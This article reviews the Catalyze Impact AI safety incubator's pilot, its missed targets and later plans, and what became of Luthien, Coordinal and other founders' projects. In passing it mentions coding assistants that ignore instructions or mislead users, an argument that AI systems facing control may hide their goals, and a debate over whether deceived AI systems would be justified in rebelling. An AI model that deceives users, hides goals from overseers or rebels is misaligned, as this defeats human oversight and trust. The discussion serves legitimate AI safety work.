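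The four testimonials in the final report are a better guide to what participants got out of the pilot. Dhyani said he started with no idea how to build a company or non-profit, and had more than a year of runway within three months of the programme's end. Gomez valued the introductions to people working on AI safety in London, and said the materials she and her co-founder produced there later supported larger grant applications. Callas said she and her co-founder raised seed funding within a few months. By then she described their work as a communications project, so they had apparently moved on from the fellowship they planned at launch.

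Mehta gave the strongest praise, writing "I cannot imagine a scenario where Coordinal would exist without Catalyze." Catalyze chose which testimonials to publish, and founders looking for money have little reason to criticise their incubator. But Mehta still spoke warmly of the programme in 2026, after giving up on Coordinal, and by then had little to gain from doing so. That makes the praise more believable, at least as an account of what Catalyze did for Mehta.

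### The targets of 2023

While raising money for the pilot in 2023, Catalyze Impact listed six signs of success. Its final report does not go through them, and none of the results it gives is enough to show that a target was met.

| Target | What is known | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At least eight researchers and eight entrepreneurs of the kind Catalyze wanted | Catalyze named 16 founders at the end, but did not sort them into these groups | Unreported |
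| At least 30% of organisations each raise more than $1 million within a year | The highest early figure was nearly $190,000 | Unreported |
| Good research within two years, such as four papers at leading machine learning conferences | The two years end in early 2027 | Unreported, and not yet due |
| More than 80% of graduates would recommend the programme | Catalyze published answers to a different question | Unreported |
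| At least three in five participants find a co-founder and still work with them four months after the programme | Seven of the eleven organisations listed one founder | Unreported, probably missed |
| Participants meet an average of 20 people in AI safety whom they could ask for a favour | Founders praised the contacts they made, but gave no numbers | Unreported |

The funding target was ambitious, because meeting it would have required four of the eleven organisations to raise more than $1 million each. The three that Bos singled out were a long way from this in mid-2025. TamperSec and Netholabs were better placed to raise that much, since both were companies looking for investors and already had something to show them. Their success would be weaker evidence of the incubator's effect, though, because they had been operating before it began.

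The target for recommendations was ambiguous from the start. Catalyze treated it as equivalent to an average score above 8, but a few very low scores could pull down the average even if more than 80% of graduates would recommend the programme.

By a rough count, 11 of the 16 founders had co-founders. Nine were in teams when Catalyze introduced them, and Mehta and Thibodeau worked together until October 2025, well over four months after the pilot. That would be 69%, enough to meet the target, but only if all 11 had found their co-founders through Catalyze. The three founders of Netholabs probably had not, which would leave at most eight of the 16. The share would be lower still if anyone took part online and left without a co-founder.

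## What has Catalyze done since the pilot?

In September 2025, seven months after the pilot ended, Catalyze advertised two full-time jobs, an Incubation Program Lead to run its programmes and a Talent Lead to find and select founders. It planned to hold several programmes a year from 2026, each aimed at an important gap in AI safety. But by March 2026 it was mainly supporting founders one at a time, and it does not appear to have announced a second cohort.

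### The plans of 2025

Catalyze was still very small. It described the new employees as its second or third hires and said they might later become co-founders. Bos remained in charge. Happenstance's *Alexandra Bos*, an online profile from November 2025, lists her as co-founder and chief executive, based in Amsterdam.

Catalyze preferred that the new staff live in the San Francisco Bay Area. It planned to open a US office by the end of 2025 and expected to sponsor visas from 2026. Staff could also work from London or elsewhere if they travelled for about one and a half to three months a year. Catalyze did not explain the move, but Thibodeau and Mehta, two founders from the pilot, were based in the Bay Area, and TamperSec, then in Germany, expected to relocate there soon.

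Catalyze had also changed its view of what AI safety lacked. In 2023 it had first thought the field was short of jobs, and then that it was short of organisations. Now it thought that money was available but too few talented people were founding organisations, much as Kidd had feared before the pilot. This is why one of the two employees would focus on recruitment, including headhunting and attending conferences.

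The claim about money is harder to reconcile with the pilot, where the sums Bos reported were a small part of what founders had asked for. Both could be true if donors had money but found few proposals convincing, as when a funder at first turned down Mehta and Thibodeau.

Catalyze expected to pay between $75,000 and $150,000 a year for each post. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended a $74,000 grant to Catalyze, which would not have covered one post for a year even at the lowest salary. The plan therefore depended on other funding, and it is unclear where that was to come from or whether Catalyze filled either post.

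### Support for one founder at a time

By 20 March 2026, when Longterm Wiki saved a copy of its programme page, Catalyze was focusing on "highly customized" individual support. It offered to help founders choose a problem and a strategy, introduce them to possible co-founders, experts and funders, and pay them a stipend so they could work full time.

This resembled Catalyze's work in early 2024, when it advised young organisations while seeking money for the pilot. With individual support, founders don't have to wait for a cohort to start, and Catalyze can spend more time on someone with an unusual idea, as Joe had recommended on LessWrong. But it is probably a worse way to find a co-founder, because two people learn much less about how they would work together from an introduction alone than from trial projects like the pilot's.

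Catalyze also widened its focus beyond technical research. Its 2025 hiring post referred to "AI safety & security", and by March 2026 it had added "resilience", which presumably means helping society withstand harm from AI. The change partly reflected work Catalyze already supported, since the pilot had included a company that protects hardware and a non-profit that protects whistleblowers.

Catalyze said it had incubated about 15 organisations, most of which had raised six- or seven-figure sums. If so, at least eight had raised $100,000 or more, compared with only two of the three that Bos had singled out in mid-2025. Catalyze gave no breakdown, so it is unclear how many had passed the $1 million mark in its 2023 targets.

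The total may also still count Mehta's and Thibodeau's merged projects separately. The higher number is not evidence of another cohort, because the four or so organisations added since the pilot could all have received individual support.

Bos also hosted public question-and-answer sessions for Catalyze on Zoom. Catalyze recorded 165 attendees at its session with Jaime Sevilla and 159 at its session with Jacob Lagerros. Sevilla left a PhD to co-found Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Lagerros co-founded Lightcone Infrastructure and now runs Ulyssean, which develops security for the data centres where advanced AI systems are trained and run. Each audience was about four times the size of the one at Catalyze's 2024 session with founders.

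Founders Catalyze supported could also join private sessions with guests including Sevilla, Chris Akin of Apollo Research and Eric Ho, chief executive of Goodfire. Goodfire studies the inner workings of AI models and had raised $150 million in a single round at a valuation of $1.25 billion.

### What became of Luthien

Luthien raised the most money of the three organisations that Catalyze Impact singled out after the pilot. Its founder later published a detailed account of what went wrong.

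Dhyani explained on Luthien's Manifund page, *Developing AI Control for Immediate Real-World Use*, that he wanted to apply AI control to ordinary problems first, such as coding assistants that ignore instructions or mislead their users. He hoped this experience would help AI companies control far more dangerous systems later. His tool, Luthien Proxy, sits between a program, such as Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code, and the AI model it uses. It can remove private information from a request, send the request to a different model, or change the answer before the user sees it.

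Luthien continued to receive money after the pilot. Dhyani's Manifund profile, *Jai Dhyani*, lists $170,470 in donations to Luthien, and Kidd was among the early donors. The largest was $125,000 in the second half of 2025, more than the $100,000 Dhyani had wanted before he hired anyone. Luthien also raised money outside Manifund, including its first large grant.

In early 2026, Luthien was still waiting for the IRS to approve its charitable status. In the meantime, Manifund had agreed to act as its fiscal sponsor for a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, in return for 5% of the grant.

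In early 2026 Dhyani and a co-founder, Scott Wofford, set up Luthien PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Catalyze had not listed Wofford among the pilot's founders. The two had joined Seldon Lab, a San Francisco programme that ran from January to April and required participants to have a for-profit company. Luthien also said that grants came too slowly for a market in which people were quickly adopting coding agents. Investors paid all the new company's costs, including salaries.

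Luthien's charter contains the kind of safeguard that Catalyze had suggested to LessWrong readers in 2023. It allows a separate body to elect a director who would protect the company's mission, but the founders put off the appointment and set no deadline for it. They also gave themselves shares with seven times the normal voting rights and signed pledges to the mission. Until that director is in place, most of this protection depends on the founders' intentions. The readers' main fear, that a safety organisation would turn into another leading AI company, hardly applies to Luthien, which makes software for controlling AI models and does not train advanced models itself.

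Apollo Research, Hobbhahn's organisation, announced a change similar to Luthien's on 20 January 2026. It reserved two board seats for independent directors and paid its non-profit market value for the intellectual property that the company took over.

Around June 2026, Dhyani left the Luthien Proxy project. He had designed the tool to work with any program, because he expected companies to build many different programs on the same few AI models. Instead, users increasingly chose Claude Code and similar general-purpose tools, which soon had their own ways to block unwanted actions. AI companies were also improving their monitoring. After OpenClaw, another program that sent requests to AI models, suddenly became popular, Anthropic and others restricted the use of their subscriptions through outside software, so Dhyani could no longer promise users that Luthien Proxy would not get their accounts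 suspended.

Dhyani was proud of the tool, which anyone can use for free, but thought it had few good uses. He also doubted that more work on it would teach people much about controlling dangerous AI. He took some comfort that others were now solving the same problems, writing, "As far as causes of failure goes, this is one of the best." By his breakdown, the project spent about $164,000, including $142,847 on salaries and related costs.

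Wofford now runs Luthien PBC, which maintains the tool and is looking for other ways to improve AI safety. The original non-profit also survived, and Dhyani returned to lead it.

### A new project from the old non-profit

Dhyani had become more sceptical of AI control itself. He argued that blocking an AI system whenever it pursues a goal of its own gives it a reason to hide such goals. His next project, Separatrix, looks for ways to give AI systems more reason to cooperate with humans than to work against them. It operates under the non-profit that developed Luthien Proxy.

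In Separatrix's *Creating conditions for cooperative strategies to dominate adversarial ones among near-future AIs*, Dhyani describes a public commitment to be honest with AI systems. He hopes future models will be trained on records of Separatrix keeping this promise, which would give them reason to trust it. Separatrix also wants to replace tests that trick a model into believing a simulation is real. Its "Honest Evals" would vary how researchers present a problem without telling the model anything false.

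Chris Leong, a commenter on Manifund, liked the idea but worried that publicising it might encourage the belief that an AI system would be justified in rebelling if people deceived it. Leong also asked whether models might consent to some deception for research. Dhyani replied that human writing is already full of people who rebel against those who deceive them, so Separatrix would add very little. He also argued that a model that knew Separatrix sometimes deceived models could never be sure a particular conversation was genuine. Separatrix therefore forbids deceiving models at least as strong as the best of early 2026. It permits deceiving most weaker models, but only if no other good method exists, other copies of the model approve, and the researchers tell the deceived copy afterwards.

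Separatrix began with about $30,000 left over from Luthien and has since received about $205,000 through Manifund. Dhyani and his long-term partner, software engineer Crystal Stellwagen, work on it full time. They wanted at least $80,000 a year each, so the donations would pay both of them for more than a year. Separatrix published its first quarterly report at the end of August 2026. Dhyani admitted that much of the first two months had gone into setting up the project.

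Separatrix has little in common with the plan Dhyani took to Catalyze, so Catalyze deserves at most indirect credit for it. But when he gave up on the original idea, he reused the organisation he had built with Catalyze's help.

### The other organisations from the pilot

Coordinal did not last as long. Its founders parted in October 2025. Two of the three organisations that Bos had called promising therefore lost a founder within about a year and a half of the pilot. Catalyze's "hits-based" approach needs a few large successes, and neither Luthien Proxy nor Coordinal became one, though this does not show that Catalyze chose badly.

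Other participants had set goals that make their progress easier to judge. Catalyze Impact reported that by early 2025 TamperSec had built two versions of its hardware and hoped to have a product ready for sale that year. Netholabs planned to publish its first brain recordings within a year and to expand tenfold the enclosures in which it records mice. Wiser Human wanted to show senior risk managers real examples of AI models getting around safeguards. Catalyze's totals do not show how much progress any of them made.

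### Other help for founders

By 2026 founders had more sources of support than when Kidd first backed Catalyze. Besides Seldon Lab, there was a Founders Residency at Constellation, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley. TamperSec had received support from Catalyze, Impact Academy and def/acc, a programme run by the start-up investor Entrepreneur First.

Kidd has since argued that AI safety undervalues founders compared with researchers. If he is right, some people who could start good organisations may never consider it, and Catalyze's plan to seek them out makes more sense than waiting for applications. But Kidd has ties to Catalyze, so his view is not independent support for the plan.

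The new programmes also make it harder to tell how much Catalyze contributes. Luthien went through both Catalyze and Seldon Lab, and each could reasonably count it as a graduate. Catalyze accepts non-profits, whereas Dhyani and Wofford needed a for-profit company to join Seldon Lab.

Catalyze and the non-profits it supports still need donors. The Long-Term Future Fund has closed, so they will have to apply to its replacement, the Transformative AI Fund. Companies like Luthien PBC can also raise money from investors.
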